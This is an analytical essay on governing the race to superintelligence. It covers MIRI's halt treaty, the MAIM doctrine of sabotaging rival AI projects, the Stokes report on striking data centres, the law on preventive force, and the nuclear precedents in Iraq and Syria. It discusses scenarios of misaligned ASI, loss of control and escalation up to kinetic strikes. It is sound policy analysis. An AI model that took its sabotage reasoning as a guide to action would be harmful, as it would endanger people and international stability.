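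The paper answers that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that leaders could end it early if the problem proved easier. It calls relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, since early AGIs might be neither good enough at the task nor trustworthy. The paper is right not to fix a test for ending the halt in advance, because nobody yet knows what convincing proof of alignment would look like. But ending the halt would require consensus on the council, so the United States or China could keep it in force long after the other had judged ASI safe, and each would wonder whether the other was only trying to catch up.

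### Political will and the US–China talks

Some critics think that no treaty can do what MIRI wants. They argue that powerful countries ignore international law when it suits them, and that leaders who believe the first ASI will bring lasting victory have a strong incentive to cheat. North Korea joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons anyway. They also say a flawed treaty might be worse than none, because careful developers would stop while authoritarian governments carried on in secret.

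But North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the NPT, so the treaty may have delayed a very determined government. The argument about incentives also depends on what leaders believe, because a leader who expected a misaligned ASI to kill everybody would see no victory in building one. There is a real danger that only careful developers would stop, but its size depends on how well inspectors could detect cheating.

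Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI argues that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly creates it. It therefore proposes reaching the agreement in stages. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries would then set up secure lines between officials and give advance notice of large training runs before negotiating limits on training.

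By November 2026, talks between the United States and China had covered a little of what the draft treaty proposes. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

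Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It would extend a 2024 understanding between the two countries to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. The incident channel resembles the secure lines in MIRI's second stage, and limits on training come in the third.

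## Sabotage as deterrence between the United States and China

MIRI's proposed treaty would give its members a written right to sabotage forbidden projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), argues that great powers don't need such permission. According to the paper, the United States, China and Russia already have reasons to sabotage a rival's attempt to build ASI, and often the means. If each government knows that the others would wreck its project before it was finished, none has much to gain from racing.

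Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Researchers at RAND, MIRI and elsewhere criticised it, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A year later, the press reported that a former White House official wanted the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres, and the specialists' debate became a public dispute.

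### Why a government might attack a rival's project

A country that races to build ASI endangers others whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it gains a system that is better at science and engineering than any human and could design weapons faster than anyone else could find defences. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might even overcome the nuclear arsenals that now deter attack. They doubt that an American promise to use ASI only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

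Hendrycks and Khoja expect the greatest danger during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely alone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could be enough if AI suddenly made the leader's research much faster. That is possible, but the evidence so far is mixed. AI progress sped up markedly in 2026, yet in December the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best models on public sale.

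If Chinese intelligence learned that an American company was about to hand its research over to AI, China would, under MAIM, start with espionage and private warnings. If the company carried on, China might covertly interfere with its training runs so that they failed or produced worse models. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres and, if nothing else worked, a kinetic strike (an attack with physical weapons). Each step would warn the Americans that China was prepared to take the next one, and give them another chance to stop.

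Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most companies are poorly protected against foreign spies, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These weaknesses matter most during training, because a company can keep copies of a finished model in many places.

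The MAIM proposal also includes measures to keep the threat from leading to war. Governments would explain in advance which activities they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would let rivals check what they were doing, for example through chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could take for preparations to race.

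The advice against strong protection is awkward because the measures that keep out a foreign military also keep out thieves and terrorists. The US government could perhaps guard its model weights closely while leaving the buildings exposed, but it would then be asking voters to pay for enormous data centres that it had deliberately left open to Chinese attack.

### What MAIM predicts and what it recommends

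*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states which feel threatened by a rival's ASI project will sabotage it, or threaten to, whether or not anyone writes a doctrine. It advises states to accept this situation, make the threats clear and build verification around them. Summaries of the paper differ on whether states may attack or only threaten to. In the paper, states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects". In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version posted on the Alignment Forum, they "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects".

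The prediction is hard to test because a training run ruined by a foreign government may look like an ordinary technical failure, and neither side has much reason to publicise it. Espionage against AI companies is fairly common, so states have probably taken the first step on the ladder, but public evidence for the higher steps is lacking. The attacks on data centres in 2026 happened during wars that had begun for other reasons (see "Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026").

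The prediction also depends on leaders taking ASI seriously. Wildeford, Delaney and MIRI's David Abecassis suspect that governments lack the foresight to consider drastic measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on foreign computers. They add that many American security analysts already understand the stakes, and that Chinese analysts probably do too.

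Some evidence supports this. *PLA Daily Translation* introduces an article on AGI and warfare by two members of China's National Defense University, one of whom, Hu Xiaofeng, designed the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT's release, policymakers in Washington became increasingly receptive to the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, which suggests that the last of these ideas has reached him.

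A hacking unit can routinely prepare to disable a data centre without first judging whether ASI is dangerous, but only a political leader can decide to attack a nuclear-armed country because of what its computers might produce. Hendrycks and Khoja show that the tools for such an attack will probably exist. They say much less about why a leader would believe a warning about ASI in time to act on it.

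A government could accept the prediction that states are inclined to attack each other's AI projects and still reject the advice to adopt a doctrine of deterrence. It might prefer to negotiate a halt or withdraw from the race, so that nobody has a reason to attack. If the prediction is wrong, adopting the doctrine could create a new danger, because governments would prepare for sabotage and expect it from others.

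### Action before the capability exists

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. But under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it produces the weapon, rather than to punish an attack afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

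| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the use of force | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is close to ASI |
| What force is for | Punishing the attacker | Stopping the project |
| What a government must know first | Who attacked | What the rival's computers are doing, and how soon they will succeed |
| If it acts too late | Surviving weapons can still retaliate | The rival may already be too strong |
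| If it acts too early | It has started a nuclear war | It has attacked a project that may be harmless |

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, including reliable retaliation and a way to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it needs neither, because a developer that expects its project to fail has a reason to stop regardless of who is responsible. They are right about retaliation. Their answer on attribution is weaker, because the steps on their escalation ladder are supposed to serve as warnings, and a warning is of little use if the target does not know who sent it or mistakes it for a software fault. The target might also blame the wrong country. An American company whose training run failed for ordinary reasons could suspect China, and the US government might respond to an attack that never took place.

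Timing is far more important than in nuclear deterrence. Submarines that survive a first strike can fire days later, and the threat of retaliation holds. Sabotage works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until ASI

with the clock starting when the rival begins whatever the attacker wants to prevent. If spies need six weeks to notice a recursion, leaders two weeks to agree on a response and the military two more to carry it out, the attack comes after ten weeks. If the recursion takes a year to produce ASI, there is plenty of time to warn the rival first and to climb the ladder slowly. If it takes a month, the attack comes six weeks too late.

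Abecassis objects to using recursion as the red line because it might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that if it proved faster, governments could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier red line. An earlier line would give governments more time, but it would also cover more ordinary research. A government that treated every large training run as a threat would almost never act too late, but almost all of its attacks would hit projects that were not about to produce an ASI.

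### The observability problem

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments cannot see a rival's AI development well enough for deterrence to be stable, and that a sudden advance could surprise them. A satellite photograph of a data centre cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. An improvement in algorithms may leave no visible trace. To learn about it, a government needs a source inside the company or access to its computers, and the information may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

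Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if the event were rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given month that a rival has begun a recursion. Suppose also that a warning system detects 90% of real cases and wrongly raises the alarm in 5% of the months when nothing has happened. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Nearly three alarms in four would be false, although the system sounds accurate. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1%, about 65% of alarms would be genuine, which might justify an urgent telephone call but would hardly justify an airstrike. Confirmation from a second, independent source as good as the first would raise the share from the original 27% to about 87%. Finding and checking that source takes time, and a faster recursion leaves less of it, so a government usually has to choose between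 getting better evidence and acting sooner.

Rehman and colleagues at RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), likewise warn that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such mistakes are dangerous but deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that any race to build ASI would have the same problem, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work. In their view, MAIM would at least give frightened governments smaller steps to take first and some means of checking on each other.

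This argument supports the prediction better than the advice. Governments would worry about a rival's secret progress even without a doctrine, but a government that has prepared attacks, announced when it will use them and staked its credibility on doing so is more likely to act on a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja are right to want verification, which would help a great deal, but it depends on a rival's cooperation. Daley's warning that inspections can give away secrets also applies here.

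### Red lines

Several critics complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable", although the word has no precise definition.

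Neither comparison fits very well. If hackers shut down the power grid, everyone will know something has happened, even if they disagree about how to respond. A company that automates its research may have no such moment, because its staff might first let AI write the code, then let it choose the experiments, and later stop checking most of the results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses some experiments more efficiently than human experts, and two governments could honestly disagree about how much further a company would have to go before it crossed the line. The law can use a vague word like "reasonable" because a court hears both sides before deciding what it means, whereas under MAIM the frightened government would decide for itself.

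Hendrycks and Khoja hope that continuing talks would narrow such disagreements. If talks fail, they suggest, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line. This could work if the disruption were small and reversible, but sabotage would be a harmful way to discover that the two sides had only understood "autonomous" differently.

They do reject some red lines, such as "AGI", as too vague to be useful. That objection became relevant a year later, when a Washington think tank wanted the government to prepare for the arrival of AGI in China.

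### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues object that a country loses its ASI project whether it stops in response to a threat or ignores the threat and suffers sabotage. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the country has little reason to stop voluntarily. Abecassis agrees that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project. Let *g* be what a country gains by getting ASI, compared with holding back, and *c* the extra harm it suffers from sabotage beyond the loss of the project. The threat deters only if

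*s* × *c* > (1 − *s*) × *g*

If the only harm from sabotage is the loss of the project, *c* is zero and the condition can never hold. If the gain is worth 10 and the extra harm is 2, sabotage has to succeed more than 83% of the time. If the attack would also bring sanctions or a war, so that the extra harm is 10, a success rate above 50% is enough. A more destructive threat is therefore a better deterrent in theory, but a war would also harm the attacker, so its rival has more reason to think it is bluffing.

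It matters that the threat of sabotage is mutual, because a country that holds back alone may fear that its rival will win, which makes racing look more attractive. If both countries can sabotage each other, holding back is safer because the rival can't win either. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same structure. MAIM could help governments that would prefer restraint but don't trust each other, though it would do little to deter one that wants ASI whatever the risk.

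Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against such a government. The government would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for recursion. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres, other states would have "ample confirmation" that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps".

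These are real benefits, but slowing a rival is a more modest aim than deterring it, and the "sober next steps" presumably involve more force, which creates the danger of nuclear war. Fortification is also poor evidence of hostile intentions. A government whose rivals have threatened to destroy its data centres has every reason to protect them, whether or not it is trying to dominate anyone. If those rivals treat the protection as proof of hostile intentions, MAIM could produce the escalation it is meant to prevent.

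In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the original argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions. Separating the claims is useful because a government terrified of a rival's ASI may still not attack. It may expect sabotage to fail, fear war more, or hope to steal the finished model. If it does attack, the developer may rebuild somewhere safer, as in the example of the delayed project in "Yudkowsky's call to enforce a shutdown by airstrike".

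The threat would also restrain the two countries unequally. US companies own far more AI compute than Chinese companies do, so if each government disabled the other's largest sites, the United States would lose more, though it could replace the chips more easily. As long as the United States leads, MAIM mainly requires it to accept that China may stop it from winning. The doctrine is therefore fairer than a plan for American supremacy, but it would be harder to persuade US policymakers to adopt it.

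### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence rather than aggression. They argue that the country seeking total dominance through ASI is the coercive one, and that a rival threatening to sabotage its project is trying to preserve a balance of power. They admit that few people yet see building ASI as a grave provocation, but they say that norms change with circumstances and that most people in 1930 would have thought nuclear deterrence absurd.

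How convincing this is depends on what the target is doing. Many people would accept that countries could defend themselves against a government that had announced it was building ASI to subdue them. But the leading AI developers are companies that sell their models to more than a billion people, and the same research could lead to a better chatbot or a weapon. An outside government would have to infer the intention to dominate from work that has other uses. The section "Preventive strikes: the law and the nuclear record" covers whether international law allows force on such grounds.

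Hendrycks and Khoja's most attractive argument is that deterrence could lead to cooperation. Governments rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and the possibility that a rival might otherwise attack would be one. An agreement to halt development would also need a way to detect and stop violations. MIRI's draft treaty relies on the same threat, but adds rules and a body to hear complaints. The two approaches could therefore be stages of one plan, with sabotage as a temporary safeguard until inspectors take over.

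Sabotage might also make cooperation less likely. A government that discovers foreign interference in its most valuable laboratories is unlikely to admit inspectors from the country responsible soon afterwards. Some cooperation has also come about without a doctrine of sabotage. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, the kind of communication that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, although neither the United States nor China had publicly adopted MAIM.

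### What Jacob Stokes wrote

*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on 27 August 2026. Stokes helps to run CNAS's research on the Indo-Pacific and previously worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks what each government would do.

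Stokes is more sceptical about AGI than the controversy suggests. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not yet treat it as its main goal and may never do so. He also argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He considers five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, control over information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad.

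The summary ends with nine recommendations. One is to run an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project, and another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wants AI talks with China, better tracking of the computing power and other inputs that AGI requires, and programmes to cushion its effects on society. The summary mentions neither bombs nor airstrikes, which led at least one online reader to conclude that journalists had made up their quotations.

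The body of the report does discuss strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, Stokes's options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical force, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. He has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, that put China close to AGI before the United States.

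He warns that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed, and that planners would have to consider the risk of a general war. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He thinks sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His "laggard state" that tries to sabotage the leader resembles the frightened rival in MAIM.

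### What he said, and what the headlines made of it

Speaking about the report at an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this with how earlier policymakers learned how nuclear weapons worked and then "work[ed] backwards from the science to the policy implications". He also said the best that could be expected from the coming talks between Trump and Xi was for both sides to find them constructive.

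Stokes listed military strikes as an option and wanted officials to prepare to judge them. He did not recommend that the United States bomb Chinese data centres, either now or as soon as China reached some milestone. The *South China Morning Post*, which broke the story, reported his position fairly closely. Its headline, as republished in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), kept the word "consider".

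Other outlets dropped the word "consider". The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented an option as an instruction and attributed it to Stokes. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026) reported in German that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres, and that Stokes wanted Washington to be ready to destroy them if a breakthrough was in sight. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), repeated the stronger version, though it noted that no attack had taken place. Wilkins kept "consider" in his headline but presented Stokes's spoken comparison with nuclear weapons as the continuation of a written sentence about bombing.

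The distinction matters, but it does not make the proposal harmless. Armies plan for many wars that nobody wants, and an exercise might well convince officials that strikes would fail. It could also leave behind a list of targets, a chain of command and people who have grown used to the idea of strikes. China cannot tell which of these the United States intends. If it prepares for the worst, it will disperse and protect its data centres, which will make them harder for American intelligence to monitor.

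Choosing AGI as the event to prevent makes matters worse. Stokes defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, and he concedes that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, in which case a president would have no clear moment to act. He recommends better tracking of AI systems' performance, which would help but could not settle an argument over which tasks count towards the definition.

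### Reactions in Washington and China

William Hartung, who analyses arms policy for the non-profit Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". He warned that it could lead to a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His objection is a sound one against a preventive strike on AGI in particular, because the harm would come from what China later chose to do with it, and Stokes himself thinks that China might not manage to do much.

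Chinese commentators were harsher. State media likened an armed attack on civilian infrastructure to terrorism, according to WinFuture. The article on 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, appeared in a video report by 看看新闻全球眼, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose title attributes the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

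Hu Xijin, the former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, warned that China would retaliate by firing missiles at the American mainland and would not limit its response to the Asia-Pacific region, according to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Hu no longer runs a state newspaper and does not speak for the government, so his threat is not a statement of policy, but it is a fair indication of how an attack might look from Beijing. Planners would need a good reason to expect China to treat the destruction of a few buildings as a limited act.

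### Fear of losing and fear of extinction

Yudkowsky fears that a misaligned ASI would kill everyone, whoever built it. Stokes includes loss of control among his five mechanisms, but it isn't his main reason for considering force. The exercise he recommends is about stopping China from getting AGI while the United States continues its own work. MAIM draws on both fears, since a government would have reason to attack whether its rival lost control of its AI or succeeded with it.

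An American strike that destroyed the leading Chinese project would keep China from dominating the world, at least until China rebuilt. It would do little to prevent extinction, because American companies would still be building the same kind of system. They might even take more risks to finish before China recovered.

A government that wants a worldwide halt can also promise to obey the same rules as its target, whereas one that wants to stay ahead is asking its target to accept second place, perhaps permanently. A great power has much more reason to fight over that. It is also unclear when a policy of staying ahead would end. If the United States built AGI first, it would have to decide whether to let China build it a few months later, and if not, how many more times it was prepared to attack.

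Fear of a rival also provides a weaker case for acting early. If AGI has to pass through factories, laboratories and armies before it changes the balance of power, the United States would have time to respond in other ways. Suppose that intelligence of a Chinese breakthrough has a 50% chance of being right, that the breakthrough has a 30% chance of leading to lasting dominance, and that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this. The strike would then prevent Chinese dominance in

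0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5%

of cases. If it also carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, it would make sense only to someone who thought Chinese dominance considerably worse than a nuclear war. These numbers are invented, but a reader who changes them will find that a strike looks good only if AGI brings dominance quickly and almost automatically. Hendrycks and Khoja believe something close to that about ASI, whereas Stokes explicitly rejects it for AGI.

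Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for a rival's AGI rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposes making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. This strategy would suit the world Stokes describes, in which power shifts gradually enough for the other side to adapt. It would also give China less to gain from sabotage, and US officials would not have to guess what a Chinese data centre was about to produce.

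## Preventive strikes: the law and the nuclear record

Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage of a rival's ASI project as self-defence, and MIRI's draft treaty invokes the same right. International law defines self-defence more narrowly. Lawyers distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later. Bombing a data centre because of what it might eventually produce would usually be preventive. Governments have already used preventive force against nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, so there is some evidence of what such strikes achieve.

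### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The ban on threats is a problem for any doctrine of deterrence by sabotage. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be.

The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace. This requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A government can also invite foreign forces onto its own territory, as Iraq did in 2014 for help against Islamic State.

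Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have started. Many others accept force against an imminent attack, and they often cite a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Israel, Britain and Australia interpret imminence more broadly, asking whether a state has reached its last opportunity to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off.

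Very few lawyers go beyond that. The Times of Israel quotes two Australian scholars, Shannon Brincat and Juan Zahir Naranjo Caceres, who wrote that preventive war "has no legal basis under international law".

### Cheats, outsiders and private operators

If a member of the MIRI treaty secretly trained a forbidden model, an attacker could argue that the member had consented to the strike by accepting Article XII when it joined. The precedents for consent in advance are not encouraging. In 1960 Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could take "action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether the clause allowed force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member country to stop genocide and similar crimes, but only after a collective decision, and the union has never used the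 power. Article XII, by contrast, would let one member judge the evidence and attack alone.

The accused government would probably withdraw its consent to a strike before it happened. The attacker would then have a weak legal case, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter duties, including the duty not to use force, priority over its other treaties. If a state breaks an arms-control treaty, the other members can suspend the treaty or impose sanctions, but the breach does not by itself permit them to use force.

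The law is much clearer for a state that never joined, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a country without its consent. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty could promise not to complain about one another's strikes, but they could not make it lawful to bomb an outsider. This is a serious gap because Scher and colleagues want the threat of strikes to deter even governments that wrongly believe ASI would be beneficial, which are the least likely to sign.

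The Security Council could fill the gap. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every country, including those outside the nuclear treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. The council could similarly declare unauthorised ASI development a threat to the peace and authorise force as a last resort. Even if the United States and China agreed, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. Russia would veto a strike on itself. Approval for a strike on North Korea is conceivable, though the council has sanctioned the country since 2006 without ever authorising force.

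When a private company runs the data centre, the simplest legal course is to ask the host government to close it or let others do so. If the government refuses, some states claim a right to act in self-defence against private groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. The United States relied on this doctrine when it bombed Islamic State in Syria. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, calls the doctrine controversial, and even its supporters require the group to have carried out an armed attack, which a company that has only trained a model has not done. A government will also seldom be unable to act, because it can cut off the electricity to any large data centre on its grid. In practice the dispute would be with an unwilling government, and the attacker would be in no better legal position than against a state that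 never joined.

### Whether building ASI could be an armed attack

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American specialists in the law of armed conflict, conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about strategic competition, where the fear is a stronger China. Someone who expects ASI to kill everybody could reply that human extinction is a different danger.

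The best legal argument for a strike would use the broad view of imminence. If nobody could stop an ASI once it existed, the last opportunity for self-defence would come during training or earlier. The 1996 advisory opinion offers some support, because the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. A lawyer could argue that if survival might excuse nuclear weapons, it should also excuse a conventional missile that protects every state.

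In March 2026 two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, suggested that some Western governments' mild reaction to that year's attack on Iran might point towards a revived right of "self-preservation", which would not require an imminent attack. They added that they would find a consensus behind such a right "highly problematic". Hendrycks and Khoja, who are not lawyers, expect governments to disrupt ASI projects "in the name of self-preservation", and argue that a bid for dominance through ASI can be considered an act of war.

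These arguments have serious weaknesses. In 1996 the court was considering which weapons a state may use, and its opinion gives no new right to strike first. The last-opportunity test assumes that an attack will come unless somebody prevents it, but experts disagree widely about whether ASI would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by misalignment would also be an accident. Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached much of Europe in 1986, and no government treated it as a Soviet attack. The legal case would be stronger against a government that had announced it would use ASI to subdue its neighbours.

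A plea of necessity suits accidents better than a plea of self-defence. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast. No government protested. But the UN's International Law Commission does not accept necessity as an excuse for breaking the most fundamental rules of international law, including the ban on aggression. The precedent might therefore help a government that sank an abandoned ship carrying chips, but not one that bombed a building in another country.

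The strongest objection is that other states could use the new right too. In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton reply to Shany and Cohen that customary law applies to every state, and that the governments attacking Iran had proposed no rule they would accept if others used it against them. The objection is especially strong for AI because the United States is ahead. If fear of a rival's ASI justified force, China and Russia would have the best claim to use it, and the first lawful targets would be American data centres. Dannenbaum and Hamilton also point out that the Charter leaves frightened governments many other tools, including sanctions, travel bans and cyber measures that fall short of force.

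Some lawyers think existing law deals poorly with new technology. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls the rules on the use of force "myopic" because they cover the start and conduct of war but neglect how states develop military technology in peacetime. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Both arguments support new rules for developers, but neither makes it lawful to bomb a country that has not accepted them.

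### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq belonged to the NPT and international inspectors were visiting the site, but Israel believed the reactor would supply plutonium for a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Israel also argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later might cause a meltdown. A government that feared ASI would have a similar reason to strike early, before training produced a model that could be copied.

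Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate militarily. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and recognised Iraq's right to compensation. The resolution imposed no sanctions.

Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Without the reactor, it had to enrich uranium, a slow and difficult process that was still under way when the Gulf War began. They conclude that Israel may have spared the American-led coalition a war against a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein.

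Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* challenges this account using new Iraqi sources. She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder technical route but also "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Other sceptics argue that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq misusing the reactor.

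Her critics doubt that Saddam needed an Israeli attack to want a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how a nuclear weapon would help Iraq fight Israel. This is compatible with much of her account, since a ruler can want a weapon for years before he pays thousands of people to build it. The disagreement is about what would have happened without the raid. The attack made matters worse if France and the inspectors would have kept Osirak peaceful, but it gained valuable time if Saddam would have got round them by the mid-1980s.

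Both sides can accept that the attack made the programme harder to detect. Inspectors kept visiting the declared parts of the Osirak site but did not discover the secret enrichment work. Outsiders learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council forced Iraq to accept much more intrusive inspections. Those inspections, together with the war, ended it.

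### Syria, 2007

Israel had better evidence in Syria. By 2007 it had photographs of a nearly complete reactor inside a building in the eastern desert, much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting the plutonium. For that reason President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor, and Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007.

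The raid destroyed the building. Syria denied that it had been a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and did not retaliate. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, maintains that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. However, Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, and civil war began there less than four years after the raid.

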